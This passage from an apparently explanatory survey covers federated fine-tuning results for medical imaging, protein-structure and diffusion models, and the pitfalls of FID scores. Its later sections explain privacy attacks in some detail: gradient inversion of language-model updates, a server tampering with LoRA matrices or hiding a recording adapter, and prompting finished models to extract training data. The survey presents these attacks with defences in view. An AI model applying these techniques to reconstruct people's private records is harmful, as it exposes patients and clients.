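Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, with or without a federation. The federation added 0.021 on average over training on each collection alone, but this gain came entirely from CheXpert. Without CheXpert, the average would be 0.830 for training alone and 0.826 for the federation.

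CheXpert is unusual because fine-tuning on its data alone made the model worse. Poudel and colleagues suspect poor labels, partly because they treated every finding marked "uncertain" as present. A hospital had more to gain from the others if its own labels were poor. PadChest's score fell by 0.028, although the federated model's confidence interval (0.82 to 0.89) is wide enough that there may have been no loss. Boutros (2026) warns in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that a federation can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy.

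Labels may also explain why the federation beat pooling on CheXpert. About half of the pooled training images came from CheXpert, but Poudel and colleagues gave every collection an equal weight in the federation. When they merged the four separately trained adapters once, the average AUC was 0.781 with equal weights and 0.743 with weights based on data size. Pooled training could achieve the same balance by drawing equally from each collection. On the other three collections, pooling beat the federation by 0.029 AUC on average, even though the pooled model made three passes over the data and the federation made five.

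How the adapters were combined also mattered. In the single merge, averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gave only 0.684, no better than the untouched model. The higher figures come from averaging the products instead, as FlexLoRA does. The study used only one random seed, so the differences of one or two hundredths could change in a repeat run.

### Five drug companies and OpenFold3

Five of the drug companies that use Apheris's software fine-tuned OpenFold3 in a real federation with private data. OpenFold3 predicts how the atoms of a protein and a drug-like molecule fit together. It follows the design of AlphaFold3 and uses a diffusion model to place the atoms. OpenFold3 has 368 million parameters, according to NVIDIA, so it is smaller than most of the language models above.

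The companies had good reason to want more data, because the main public archive holds over 240,000 protein structures but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced in October that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda would join AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson. Later that month, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported on the plan to build a better tool without giving away company secrets. In November, an interviewee from the OpenFold3 project told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the model's performance would be public. These reports did not yet show that the federation worked.

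Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the companies trained the model. Each had 16 H100 GPUs, and training took nearly a month. Each update was about 2 GB, too large for an adapter, so they seem to have trained all the model's parameters. A slow network connection at one company would delay the other four.

Much of the work came before training. The companies prepared their structures in different ways, so they had to agree on a common format, quality thresholds and rules for which structures to include. They also needed a way to coordinate how they split the data into training and test sets without showing each other their structures. If each company had split its data independently, a structure that one used for testing might have closely resembled one that another used for training, which would have inflated the federated model's test score.

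Apheris has since published results from testing the models on 1,056 private structures that the companies had kept out of training. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the share of predictions placing the drug-like molecule within 2 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its real position was 10 percentage points higher for the federated model than for the best public model. The share that reproduced the contacts between molecule and protein well enough was 11 points higher. A headline on the same page rounds both gains to 11.

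A lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenFold3 starts from random noise, so its predictions vary from run to run, but not by much on average. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) fine-tuned it nine times on public structures of one protein family and tested each version with five sets of noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between sets was 0.0045, even with only 85 test structures. Apheris used different measures, but it tested on 1,056 structures, so the sampling error of each share is at most about 1.5 percentage points.

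The lead over public models mostly shows that private data help, which a company could have found out by fine-tuning a model on its own data. The case for a federation depends on the comparison with the single-company models. Apheris says that the federated model beat all of them, but its summary doesn't give the margin. The test structures also came from all five companies, so a model trained only on Takeda's data, for example, was tested mostly on other companies' structures. Takeda would need to know which model better predicts its own structures.

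There is also no model trained on the companies' pooled data to compare with. Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* reports that, in earlier experiments with OpenFold3 and a similar model, Boltz-1, federated training could match centralised training with the right settings. That makes it less likely that federated training produced a much worse model, but those experiments did not involve five companies' private data. Outsiders can't test the finished model either, since its weights belong to the companies that took part.

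The companies themselves can compare the shared model with their own models on any structures they like. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, which will train a model to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. The second project has no results yet, but three of the five companies joined again after seeing how the first model performed, which is some evidence that they found it useful.

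## How are diffusion models trained across institutions?

The five drug companies trained a diffusion model on private data in a real federation. Most other studies of federated diffusion models use small public image datasets and simulated clients. They also usually train the denoising network from scratch, so they test whether averaging works for such networks but not how well a federation could fine-tune a large image generator.

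A diffusion model uses a single network for all 1,000 noise levels, so averaging the clients' models affects every step of image generation. At the highest noise levels, clients have little reason to learn different predictions, because almost nothing of their images remains. At lower levels, the best guess at the noise depends on what the training images usually show. If one client has only photos of shirts and another has only photos of trousers, the first learns to treat any faint outline as a shirt and the second as trousers.

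A client's model also can't learn to generate something absent from its training data. In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (Patel, Zhang and Wang, 2025), each of two clients had 5,000 images of five handwritten digits and only 50 images of the other five. Models trained on one client's data often generated a common digit when prompted for a rare one, such as confusing a 4 with a 7. The client's training loss would barely reflect these errors, because so few of its images show the rare digits.

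Researchers evaluate diffusion models by generating thousands of images and comparing them with real ones, because a new image has no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of the two sets differ, so a lower score is better.

### One round for a denoising network

An early experiment, by de Goede, Cox and Decouchant (2024), in *Training Diffusion Models with Federated Learning*, applied plain FedAvg to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey pictures of clothing. With five clients that each hold 12,000 pictures, one round goes like this:

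1. The server sends every client the current network, which has about three million parameters.
2. A client takes 128 of its pictures, adds noise to each at a random level, and trains the network for one step to guess that noise.
3. The client does the same with the rest of its pictures and goes through the whole set five times, which takes about 470 steps. Then it returns the network.
4. The server averages the five networks.

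In one round, each client trains on about 60 noised images per noise level. A hospital with 200 images would train on only one per level, so its update would depend much more on chance.

After 15 rounds, the FID was 39 with two or five clients and 61 with ten. A model trained on the pooled data for 15 passes scored 43, and de Goede and colleagues judged images with an FID below 72 acceptable. The worse result with ten clients may be due to fewer training steps rather than averaging. With five clients, each took about 7,000 steps in total, as many as the pooled model, but with ten, each took only half as many.

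### Sharing only part of the network

The network in these experiments is a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the noisy image into increasingly coarse feature maps, a bottleneck processes them, and a decoder expands them into a full-size estimate of the noise.

The same study tried sending only some of these parts. In one version, the clients work in pairs, and in each round one returns its encoder and the other its decoder. In the others, clients train the encoder locally and never share it. These are the FID scores with five clients:

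| What clients share | Traffic saved | Even split | Uneven labels ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | Uneven amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 39 | 43 | 23 |
| Everything, but each returns only part | 25% | 41 | 61 | 39 |
| Bottleneck and decoder | 41% | 53 | 72 | 122 |
| Decoder only | 74% | 51 | 75 | 139 |

Sharing only the decoder worked tolerably when the clients had similar data and badly when they didn't. The shared decoder has to work with features from five encoders that have never been averaged with one another. With an even split, the five clients' own models still had FIDs between 35 and 71. The good FID of 23 for full sharing with uneven amounts of data is unexplained. One client may have held most of the pictures and so taken more training steps, but with ten clients, uneven amounts made the FID worse.

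An institution would gain almost nothing from the saving, because the whole network is 12 MB at 32 bits per parameter and takes about one second to send at 100 Mbit/s.

### FedAvg on larger images

In *FedDM*, Vora, Bouacida and colleagues (2024) used ten clients, six in each round, and images of up to 256 by 256 pixels. FedAvg came close to pooled training on Fashion-MNIST (5.44 against 5.07), on the small colour photos of CIFAR-10 (6.16 against 5.38) and on the celebrity faces of CelebA (6.94 against 6.73). The gap was wider on photos of churches, the largest images (12.49 against 9.07). Vora and colleagues conclude that federated training gets harder at higher resolution. However, the church model was also the only latent diffusion model, a kind that compresses images first and learns to remove noise from the compressed version.

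Some of the results are inconsistent. The same CIFAR-10 settings gave an FID of 6.16 in one comparison and 7.24 in another. The FID was above 15 with five clients, much worse than with ten, whereas using more clients worsened the results in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

Vora and colleagues also offer a proof that federated diffusion training converges, but it makes the unsuitable assumption that every client's denoiser brings any two images closer together. Repeated denoising would then turn every starting image into the same picture, apart from some remaining noise. The proof also tracks how images change during repeated denoising, not how the parameters change during training.

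FIDs from different studies are not comparable. Two studies each trained a model on the same pooled clothing pictures, and one model scored 43 while the other scored 5.07. The studies used different networks and scored different numbers of generated images, 5,000 in one and 50,000 in the other.

### FedDDPM: correcting the average with generated images

When clients hold different classes, the server could correct the averaged model if it had a balanced set of images. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models*, have the clients' own models generate one. Their method is called FedDDPM:

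1. Before the first round, every client trains a diffusion model on its own data and uploads it.
2. The server generates images with each of these models, a tenth as many as the client has real ones, and puts them together in an auxiliary dataset.
3. The clients and the server carry out a normal round of FedAvg.
4. The server trains the averaged model on the auxiliary images for a few passes and sends out the result. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

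FedDDPM+, a version that requires less computation, corrects the model only once. Every ten rounds, the server generates 500 images and computes their FID. When the FID has almost stopped changing, the server ends the federated training and corrects the model by training it on the auxiliary images for 20 or 30 passes. Computing the FID requires statistics of the real images, which the clients would have to supply.

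Peng and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, 15 of which took part in each round. The FIDs were:

| Method | One or two classes per client | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 39.3 | 35.3 | 28.7 |
| SCAFFOLD | 29.7 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| FedDDPM | 22.3 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| FedDDPM+ | 21.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 were similar. On handwritten digits, FedDDPM reduced the FID from 5.8 to 1.9 when the data was split most unevenly. The study didn't compare FedDDPM with a model trained on the pooled real images, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between federated and pooled training it closes.

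Training the local models also requires a lot of computing from the clients, with 400 passes over each client's data on CIFAR-10. With FedAvg, a client makes about 450 passes on average in total, so FedDDPM nearly doubles the work. FedDDPM+ stops after about 300 rounds instead of 600, but because of the 400 initial passes, a client still does more work than with FedAvg.

The convergence result limits the mean squared size of the average loss's gradient to at most the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. A gradient near zero means that training has settled, possibly in a poor solution, and guarantees nothing about the images. Besides standard assumptions about smoothness and random variation, the proof requires the auxiliary images to have the same distribution as the real ones. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues measured an FID of 17.4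 for auxiliary images, so the two distributions were not quite the same.

That FID of 17.4 is also better than the finished FedDDPM model's 21.7 on the same split. By this measure, the federation would have done better to keep the 100 local models and generate some images with each. But each client trained 400 times on only about 500 images, so its model may have copied some of them. Copies would improve the score, because Peng and colleagues computed the FID against the training images. The method also requires every client to trust the server, because it can generate images that resemble any one client's data.

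### FedPhD: more frequent averaging and a smaller network

*FedPhD* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts edge servers between the clients and the central server. The edge servers average their clients' models after every pass over the data, and the central server combines these averages after every fifth pass. Each client chooses an edge server at random, but is more likely to choose one whose mix of classes its data would make more even. The averages also give more weight to models trained on an even mix. After some rounds, the central server prunes 44% of the network's 35.7 million parameters.

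They tested it with 20 clients and two edge servers. Each client had two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or faces from only one of four groups in CelebA, such as young women. The FIDs were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| FedAvg, even split | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| FedAvg, averaging every five passes | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| FedAvg, averaging after every pass | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| FedPhD | 16.7 | 8.3 |

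On CIFAR-10, almost all of the improvement came from averaging more often, which plain FedAvg can also do. Long and colleagues smoothed only the pooled model's parameters with a running average over training steps, which gave it an advantage over the federated models and may explain part of the gap between 8.7 and 12.0.

SCAFFOLD, which corrects client drift, helped in Peng and colleagues' tests, but here it scored 43.9 on CIFAR-10, far worse than plain FedAvg. Institutions therefore can't yet assume that a drift correction will work for diffusion models.

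Long and colleagues say that FedPhD reduces communication by up to 88% compared with a version of FedAvg in which clients send their models after every pass. Compared with ordinary FedAvg, the saving is 40%, and even this depends on giving less weight to transfers to a nearby edge server than to those to the central one. A FedPhD client sends almost three times as much data as a FedAvg client, because it sends a pruned model of 78 MB five times in the period in which a FedAvg client sends one of 137 MB once. The method may suit phones with an edge server close by, but hospitals in different cities would probably gain nothing from the extra layer of servers, and they would also have to disclose how common each class is in their data.

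### Designs without averaging

Clients in a federation can also keep their networks separate. In *Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2025), isolated groups of machines each train their own diffusion model, called an expert, on one cluster of images. During generation, a small router network selects suitable experts based on the noisy image. *Paris* (2025) presents an open-weight image generator trained this way, and in *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) the experts can have different training objectives.

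These projects first sorted all the images by content, so that one expert might get portraits and another landscapes. Hospitals can't do this, since their images are already divided among them and each hospital has images of many kinds. The router also has to learn which expert suits which image, so whoever trains it needs examples from every cluster. *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (2026) studies this problem for medical images, where the server may have few labelled examples.

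Patel and colleagues divide the work by noise level instead. Each client trains a private denoiser for the last, least noisy steps. It also sends heavily noised copies of its images to the server, which trains one shared denoiser on the copies from all clients. To generate an image, the shared model turns pure noise into a noisy picture, and the client's own model finishes it. For the two clients that had only 50 images of some digits, this produced clearly better images of those digits than training alone. Because clients send out noised copies, their data no longer strictly stays with them, and privacy depends on how much noise they add.

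### Large text-to-image models

Very little research exists on federated fine-tuning of the models that people actually use to make images from text. It amounts to a handful of small experiments, mostly with Stable Diffusion and LoRA:

- In *Federated Learning-Empowered AI-Generated Content in Wireless Networks* (2023), clients taught Stable Diffusion an artistic style. They trained a LoRA adapter in sequence instead of in parallel.
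- Wang, Tian and colleagues' comparison of one round with three included a test on Stable Diffusion with five clients.
- *Edge-Assisted Collaborative Fine-Tuning for Multi-User Personalized Artificial Intelligence Generated Content (AIGC)* (2025) trains a personal model for each user and a shared model with several LoRA adapters, and groups users by their prompts.
- *FedMMKT* (2025) takes a different route and improves a server's text-to-image model with the help of models that clients have trained for other tasks.
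- Flower, which makes open-source software for federated learning, hosts an example that averages LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion. It uses 400 photos of flowers and runs for five rounds.

None of these is a test on private images from several institutions. The controlled comparisons with pooled training used much smaller models. FedPhD's network had 35.7 million parameters before pruning, while FLUX.1-dev, which *FreeFuse* (2025) counts among the leading open models, has 12 billion. FLUX.1-dev is also a transformer rather than a U-Net, so it has no U-Net encoder and decoder to share separately. CIFAR-10 images are small too, at 32 by 32 pixels, which is about a thousandth of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image.

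Fine-tuning may well be easier than these small experiments suggest. A base model can already generate most things, so a client with no images of a class can start with a model that generates them, and training a small adapter is less likely to erase that ability than training the full model. One result suggests the same. *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025) split CIFAR-10 so that each client had mainly one or two classes. Its federated LoRA method reached an FID of 35.4, compared with 52.9 for FedAvg on the full model and 89.6 for clients training alone. LoRA on the pooled data scored 28.1. But the generator appears to have been a generative adversarial network, an older type of image model, so the result may not apply to diffusion models.

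Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately also causes error in image generators, but none of the comparisons of exact and inexact averaging described earlier tested these models.

### What a good FID can hide

To compute the FID, researchers pass every image through a network trained for image recognition, which turns it into a list of about 2,000 numbers. They then compare the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these numbers between the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

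$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With only one number per image, this would be $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a rare disease. The number averages 5 for these X-rays and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A generator that never produces the rare disease but is otherwise perfect has an FID of 0.016. Another generator includes the disease but makes every image slightly too bright, which shifts the number by 0.2 and gives an FID of 0.04. The first generator gets the better (lower) FID, although the rare disease may be the reason the hospital joined the federation.

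A milder version of this appears in *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (Shaji, Kurian and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to generate 3D brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. It used 7,321 labelled scans from two research collections, divided among five sites by study phase and scanner type, so the differences between sites are real. Plain FedAvg had a better FID than pooled training, 1.14 against 1.84 (both in thousandths, and from a network trained on medical images). But the federated scans were more alike. For healthy brains, their average similarity to one another was 0.918, compared with 0.905 for the pooled model and 0.896 for real scans.

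Shaji and colleagues suggest that averaging draws the model towards anatomy common to all sites. Such a model produces fewer unusual brains, but its average scan is closer to the average real one, and the difference between these averages made up at least 90% of the FID. Differences in training could also matter. The pooled model used batches of 160 scans and took about 46 steps per pass, while the sites used batches of 20 and took roughly 50 to 90 steps each.

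The FID also can't distinguish a new image from a copy of a training image. Shaji and colleagues scored a random selection of real training scans as if a model had generated them, and got an FID of 0.016 on the same scale. A generator that only reproduced its training scans would therefore score about 70 times better than the federated model, even though the comparison scans came from other patients. An excellent FID could mean that the model is exposing the patient scans the federation wants to protect.

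Missing classes and copied training images require separate checks. A federation can find missing classes by generating images of each class and comparing them with real ones from each site. It can find copies by searching for the training image closest to each generated one. *FederatedFactory* (2026) did this by comparing pixels and found that the generated images differed from their closest matches in pose and background. But comparing pixels can miss a copy that is mirrored or slightly shifted. In a real federation, nobody holds all the training images, so each institution would have to search its own.

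## What can others learn about the training data?

A generator that copies its training images can expose them to anyone who uses it. The server can also learn about the training data before the model is finished, because it receives updates that clients computed from their records. A gradient inversion attack reconstructs training examples from such updates.

### Why a gradient contains its input

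Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, so its output is $h = Wx + b$. Backpropagation calculates the output error $\delta$, which measures how the loss changes with each number in $h$. The gradients are then

$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top, \qquad \nabla_b L = \delta$$

Each row of the first gradient is the input $x$ multiplied by one entry of $\delta$. If $x$ is (2, 5) and $\delta$ is (0.1, −0.3), the rows are (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.6, −1.5). Dividing the first row by 0.1, the first entry of the bias gradient, recovers (2, 5).

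In a language model's first layer, $x$ is a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token. The server has the base model, so it can look up which token an embedding belongs to.

A real batch contains many tokens, and each row of the gradient is a mixture of all their embeddings. But if a batch has 100 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, all the rows lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, called the span of the inputs, of the 4,096-dimensional embedding space. The embedding of a token that wasn't in the batch almost certainly lies outside this span, so the server can test whether each token in the vocabulary was in the batch by checking whether its embedding lies inside. The test fails when the batch has so many tokens that their span fills the whole space.

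### What LoRA changes

LoRA freezes $W$, so clients send only the gradients of $A$ and $B$:

$$\nabla_B L = \delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top\delta\, x^\top$$

The gradient of $B$ contains only $Ax$, which at rank 16 has 16 numbers, compared with 4,096 in $x$. The gradient of $A$ is zero at the first training step because $B$ starts at zero. From the second step on, it contains $x$ itself.

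But that gradient has only 16 rows. If the batch has more than 16 tokens, and a clinical note has hundreds, the rows cover only part of the inputs' span, and even tokens that were in the batch will usually fail the test. This makes LoRA updates harder to invert, but it doesn't guarantee that inversion will fail, because the client sends separate rows for each of the model's many adapted layers.

### From single sentences to batches of 128

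LAMP, an attack from 2022, starts with stand-in text and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the client's. A separate language model helps put the words in a plausible order. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) say in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that LAMP depends on unrealistic conditions, because the attacker has to know the exact length of each text and the client has to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Their own attack needs neither condition and recovered up to 92.9% of the data in benchmark tests on models like BERT, an older language model.

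DAGER, from 2024, uses the span test instead and can recover whole batches exactly. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, compared both attacks with a new one. The attacker is a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. It sees one client's gradient for the full model, averaged over a batch of texts but not over several clients. These are the percentages of the original words that reappeared in the reconstructions, for film reviews of up to 512 tokens and the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J:

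| Attack | 1 review | 2 reviews | 4 reviews | 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| DAGER | 99.2 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 69.3 |
| SOMP | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 88.4 |

Eight such reviews can total 4,096 tokens, as many as GPT-J's embeddings have dimensions, which explains why DAGER gets worse. Besides testing single tokens, SOMP assembles likely sentences and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the one the client sent. It recovered some meaningful text even with 128 reviews. But it relies on gradients of the model's attention matrices, which LoRA clients don't send because they freeze those matrices.

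*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents UTR, an attack on bottleneck adapters, which pass the signal through a narrower layer of neurons and then expand it again. UTR also assumes that the server sees each client's gradient. The attack works only if one adapter sits right after the embedding layer, where each input still represents a single token.

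For Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstructions were perfect at every batch size from 16 to 128, whether scored on single words or on pairs of neighbouring words. For GPT2-Large, they were nearly perfect at a batch size of 32, but at 64 the score fell to zero on two of the three datasets.

The likely reason is the width of the adapter. Chen and colleagues show that UTR can identify at most as many different tokens as the adapter has neurons. They made the adapters half as wide as the model, with 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 64 film reviews probably contain more than 640 different tokens. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the cause is GPT-2's attention, which doesn't cover later tokens, but Qwen2.5's attention works the same way.

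UTR's near-perfect scores don't show that ordinary LoRA updates leak this much. Chen and colleagues state that UTR would not directly apply to other types of adapter, and a rank-16 LoRA adapter is one-fortieth as wide as the adapter in GPT2-Large.

### After many local steps

UTR and most of the SOMP tests assume that a client sends its gradient after a single batch. In FedAvg, a client takes many steps before sending an update, and the server receives only the total change in the weights.

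A client that sends only the total change in its parameters after several training steps can still reveal information about its texts. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, the parameters barely move, so each step's gradient is close to what it would have been at the starting point. The total change is then roughly the learning rate times the sum of these gradients, as if the client had processed all its texts in one large batch.

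Li and Li tested SOMP with GPT-2 on short film reviews. SOMP recovered 99.1% of the words when the client made two passes over its data, and 95.7% when the client made 20. With ten passes, reducing the learning rate to a tenth raised recovery from about 95% to 99.8%.

The description of this test doesn't give the number of texts per client, which matters because SOMP's reconstructions were much worse in its largest batches than in small ones. A hospital with 1,000 notes of 500 tokens would mix 500,000 tokens in one update, at least seven times as many as in those largest batches.

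Adam also makes inversion harder because each step depends on running averages of earlier gradients, and different training runs can produce the same total change (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*). But a client that trains on the same notes in every round gives the server a new mixture of the same inputs each time. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attackers have begun to combine leakage from several rounds.

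### Tampered models

A malicious server can study the clients' updates and also choose what the clients train. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes a server that sends out a base model and LoRA matrices it has tampered with. The server reverses LoRA's usual starting values, making $A$ zero and $B$ non-zero, so the gradient of $A$ already contains the inputs at the first training step. The altered base model makes one token dominate each row of that gradient. The rank limits how many tokens one layer can expose, but different layers expose different tokens, so the server can recover more than that limit.

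With rank-4 adapters and single texts of 16 tokens, the server recovered nearly all of the text from RoBERTa models. With batches of 64 texts, it recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens. Longer texts were harder to reconstruct. The tampering isn't designed to keep the model useful, so clients would eventually notice that training isn't working, but the server needs only one round to recover text.

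Shi and colleagues' attack, NeuroImprint, is harder to notice. It leaves the base model intact and hides a mechanism for recording training texts in an adapter next to the embedding layer. Each text is meant to activate its own neuron, and only that neuron's parameters change in response. Because each neuron changes just once, Adam's running averages don't mix the texts. The next layer cancels the adapter's output, so the model performs as usual.

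In one experiment, ten simulated clients with 800 texts each trained for 16 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On news articles and reading-comprehension questions, the server recovered 53% to 77% of one client's texts, depending on the model and dataset. The reconstructions were imperfect. In one example, dates and place names were correct, but many small words were replaced with others.

The attack worked even though the clients used secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. The server sent all the other clients an adapter whose neurons almost never activate, so the sum of the updates contained little besides the victim's update.

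NeuroImprint leaves traces. With BERT and texts of 384 tokens, the recording layer needs about 49 million parameters, nearly half as many as BERT. The layer also needs an unusual activation function, and a LoRA adapter can't do the recording because its low rank loses too much information. Clients that agree in advance on the training code and the adapter's design would have a good chance of noticing these traces.

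### What the finished model gives away

Anyone who can prompt the finished model may be able to extract training data without seeing a single update. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested this with four clients, one of which tries to learn about the others' data. The clients fine-tuned Llama models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for 60 rounds and used each email only once. In the main test, the attacker gives the shared model the first 80% of an email and lets it write the rest. These are the shares of emails for which the model's ending was almost identical to the real one:

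| Rounds | 1B | 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 21–30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Leakage grew with more training and, on average, with larger models. Each figure comes from about 1,000 emails, so the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear.

A client also sees every intermediate version of the shared model. The attacker used these versions to favour words that had become more probable since the previous round, which increased the leakage from the 8B model by 13%.

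Guo and colleagues then looked for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and links in the best 30% of the reconstructions. The 8B model reproduced 14 of 84 such details (17%) after three rounds and 44 of 118 (37%) after 60. These percentages would be lower for a random selection of emails. Emails also often end with names that appeared at the beginning, which a model can copy without having memorised anything.

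LoRA at rank 32 reduced the leakage, but not reliably. The 1B and 3B models leaked little, but they also learned little from the emails. The 13B model began to leak soon after training started.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Simple Yet Effective*, where one client could extract up to 56.6% of another's personal details. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on Chinese legal documents divided among five simulated clients. The attacker takes phrases that come before names, addresses or birthdays in its own documents and has the shared model continue them, so it doesn't need any of the victim's text.

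To get Qwen1-8B to produce 56.6% of the victim's 8,870 details, the attacker used three million phrases and 15 continuations of each, or about 9,000 outputs for every correct detail. With 71,000 phrases, the model produced 22.9%. The attacker couldn't tell which outputs were correct, and a correct birthday doesn't reveal whose it is.

Most of these details didn't come from the federated training. When Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on the base models, Baichuan2-7B produced 2,566 of the victim's details before fine-tuning and 2,568 after. Qwen1-8B produced 2,319 before and 2,483 after. Masking the labelled personal details in the training documents only reduced the number that Qwen1-8B produced from 2,034 to 2,017.

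Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the base models may have seen the same public documents during pre-training. To rule this out, they also tested two models that they say had no Chinese legal documents in their pre-training data. After one round of fine-tuning, these models produced 23% and 26% of the details. But a million outputs will contain many common names, dates and districts, and some will match the victim's by chance. A better control would measure the share of details the outputs match from documents that no client trained on. If that share were just as high, most of the attack's matches would be due to chance.

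### Diffusion models

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that diffusion models can reproduce individual training images almost exactly, especially images that occur many times in the training data. Shi and colleagues argue that such attacks are unsuitable for fine-tuning data, which makes up only a small fraction of all the data a model is trained on. But institutions usually train on their own images many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

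Even a model that never copies an image can reveal whether someone's scan was in the training set. If the model predicts the noise added to that scan unusually well, it probably trained on the scan. Testing for this is called membership inference. If a federation trains only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's scan was included also learns that the person has had a cancer diagnosis.

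Updates from diffusion models can also leak training images. In *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 128-by-128-pixel images of faces and bedrooms that looked almost identical to the originals. Their server used the trained diffusion model to restrict its search to realistic images, then adjusted the pixels until the resulting gradients matched those the client had shared.

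However, this server chose the noise $\epsilon$ and the step $t$ itself. Normally, clients draw both at random, so the server has to work out the noise as well as the image. Huang and colleagues also built an attack for this harder case, but tested it on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Their comparisons with earlier attacks used one image per update. *GUIDE* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to clean up reconstructed images, calls single-image batches unrealistic for federated training. For example, each update in the federated experiment with clothing pictures combined hundreds of large batches.

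Sami and colleagues describe Yao's 2024 attack on LoRA fine-tuning of a diffusion model. The attacker first has to train another network on public images similar to the private ones, so a federation of hospitals with common chest X-rays would be easier to attack this way than one with images of a rare disease.

### Which threats are realistic under a contract?

In a consortium of hospitals or banks, the members know who runs the server, and the contract can forbid any attempt to reconstruct data. A server operator who hands out a tampered model risks being caught, because every client keeps a copy of it. Members can make tampering harder by downloading the base model directly from its developer, agreeing on the adapter's design and starting values, and checking that they all received identical files. These precautions are worth taking even if everyone trusts the operator, since an intruder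 or a dishonest employee could also tamper with the server.

Studying the updates is harder to detect, because an operator can copy them and analyse them years later with better methods. The risk is greatest when clients send gradients for the full model after a few steps on short texts. None of the attacks above has recovered long documents from ordinary LoRA updates after hundreds of steps with Adam, so this attack is less likely to succeed on them today, but they haven't been proven safe. The members should therefore require the server to delete each update after combining it with the others.

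The most realistic threat is someone extracting training data from the finished model. Every member receives the model legitimately and can prompt it on its own computers, where nobody else sees the prompts. If the consortium releases the model, people who never signed the contract may use it too.

Before a release, members can test whether the model has memorised their records without showing those records to each other. Each member prompts the model with the beginnings of some of its own training records and of similar records it kept out of training. If the model completes the training records clearly better, it has memorised some of them. Finding no clear difference doesn't rule out leakage, because an attacker may find better prompts.

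## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Members of a federation can test the finished model for known kinds of leak, but not for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can find out, however much the attacker already knows. It relies on random noise during training, so the same data could produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\epsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit of data and any set $S$ of possible results,

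$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Suppose $D$ includes a certain patient's scan and $D'$ doesn't. With a small epsilon, training is almost as likely to produce any given model from $D'$ as from $D$, so someone with the model can learn little about whether the scan was there. Delta allows for rare failures. A procedure that published one random record out of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.001, so delta has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

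Leaving delta aside, seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that the scan was in the training data by at most $e^\epsilon$:

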